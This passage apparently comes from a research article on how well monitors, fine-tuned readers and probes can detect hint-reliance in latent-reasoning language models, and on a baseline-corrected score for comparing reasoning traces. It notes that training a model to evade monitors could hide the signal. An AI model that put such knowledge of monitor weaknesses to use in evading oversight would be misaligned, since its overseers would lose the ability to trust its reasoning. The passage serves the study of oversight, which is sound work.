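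Vocabulary projection nearly closed the gap for the latent models in mathematics, raising both models' scores from 0.81 to 0.89. It didn't help in question answering. The tokens nearest to CODI's states were words such as "typically" and "especially", and those nearest to SIM-CoT's were mostly single letters or fragments.

SIM-CoT's decoder did worse than projection in mathematics, although its output looked more like reasoning. For a problem about savings on two tubs of ice cream and four packets of milk, it wrote 2 × 2 = 4 once and 4 × 0.5 = 2 five times. Both equations are relevant, but the final addition is missing. In question answering, the decoder collapsed to a stock phrase, producing lines such as "People tend to go to a vacation in a house" when asked about the US gold reserve or where to buy fish. The monitor that received these lines still scored 0.80, because it was also given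 the question and the answer. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the decoded trace was informative.

A contradiction between a trace and an answer is also harder to interpret when the trace is decoded from latent states than when the model wrote it. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) uses GPT-4o to rate the agreement between decoded thoughts and the model's answer from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.5 for correct answers and 0.26 for wrong ones. The paper treats this difference as a sign of faithfulness, but low agreement could mean either that the model ignored its latent states or that the decoder misread them.

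### What the probe reads

The probe at the answer did best in most settings, and its scores in mathematics were nearly the same for all four regimes. These results are the main evidence for Ferreira and colleagues' conclusion that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on the form of reasoning.

This result is weaker evidence about the traces themselves, because the probe read the hidden states at the answer and worked just as well on the model that had no trace. It does show that someone with access to the weights can detect this behaviour without reading any reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues also trained probes on the reasoning positions alone. In mathematics, reading the text mostly beat probing when the steps were written, while probing beat reading the projected tokens when the steps were latent. In question answering, the probes had some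 advantage, but scores were generally lower for all the models.

When the questions changed, monitors' scores fell more for the latent models than for the written-steps model, a difference that an average over familiar questions would not show. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, most monitors lost only a few hundredths. On SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, the answer probe's score fell by 0.05 for the written-steps model, 0.17 for CODI, and 0.25 for SIM-CoT, which left SIM-CoT at 0.53, barely above chance.

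Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested one small base model, two latent methods, two kinds of task and one kind of hint, and they had to train the models to rely on the hint. A wrong hint or a hint in the prompt's metadata might be easier or harder to detect. Other researchers have found that latent models don't need their latent states for question answering, which may explain why the latent traces from that task contained so little signal. The experiments also didn't include training that rewards a model for evading the monitor, which could hide the signal in both text and hidden states.

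### Correcting a score for its baseline

To compare forms fairly, a researcher can calculate how much of the room above the baseline the trace fills:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A value of 0 means the trace added nothing, 1 means it supplied everything the baseline lacked, and a negative value means it misled the reader. Cohen's kappa has the same form, with chance agreement as the baseline. Selectivity only subtracts its control score, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts the same as a rise from 90% to 100%, although the second removes every remaining error.

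If a reader must detect some behaviour from the question and the trace, the baseline is the same reader's accuracy when the trace comes from another problem. The numbers below are invented.

| Reader | Trace | Accuracy | Baseline | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Text | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Weak | Latent | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Strong | Text | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Strong | Latent | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

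The text is twice as informative as the latent trace for the weak reader, but the latent trace is more informative for the strong reader. This could happen if the text omitted something that decided the answer, while the latent states stored it in a form that only the strong reader could extract. Switching from the weak reader to the strong one raises the text's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.88, but its corrected score doesn't change, because the strong reader is also better at working from the question alone. Both rankings are correct, but each applies only to its reader. A researcher who used the strong reader for the latent trace and the weak reader for the text would also find the latent trace more informative, but could conclude little about either trace from that result.

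A decoder can outperform the model that produced the states. Ouali and colleagues' decoder reached the correct answer from FLaRe's latent traces on 62.6% of questions, compared with 59.1% for the model itself.

The correction also shows a gap in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison. For CODI on mathematics, the fine-tuned monitor had an AUROC of 0.81 when given the question and answer, and 0.89 when also given the projected latent states. Applying the formula to these values gives (0.89 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about 0.42. For question answering, it gives about −0.05.

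The written-steps model has no matching baseline, because its fine-tuned monitor always read the steps along with the answer. Using the immediate-answer model's 0.87 as the baseline gives the written steps a corrected score of about 0.38 in mathematics, slightly below CODI's. Using CODI's 0.81 instead gives 0.58, well above CODI's corrected score. A monitor trained on the written-steps model's answers, with the steps hidden, would provide the missing baseline.
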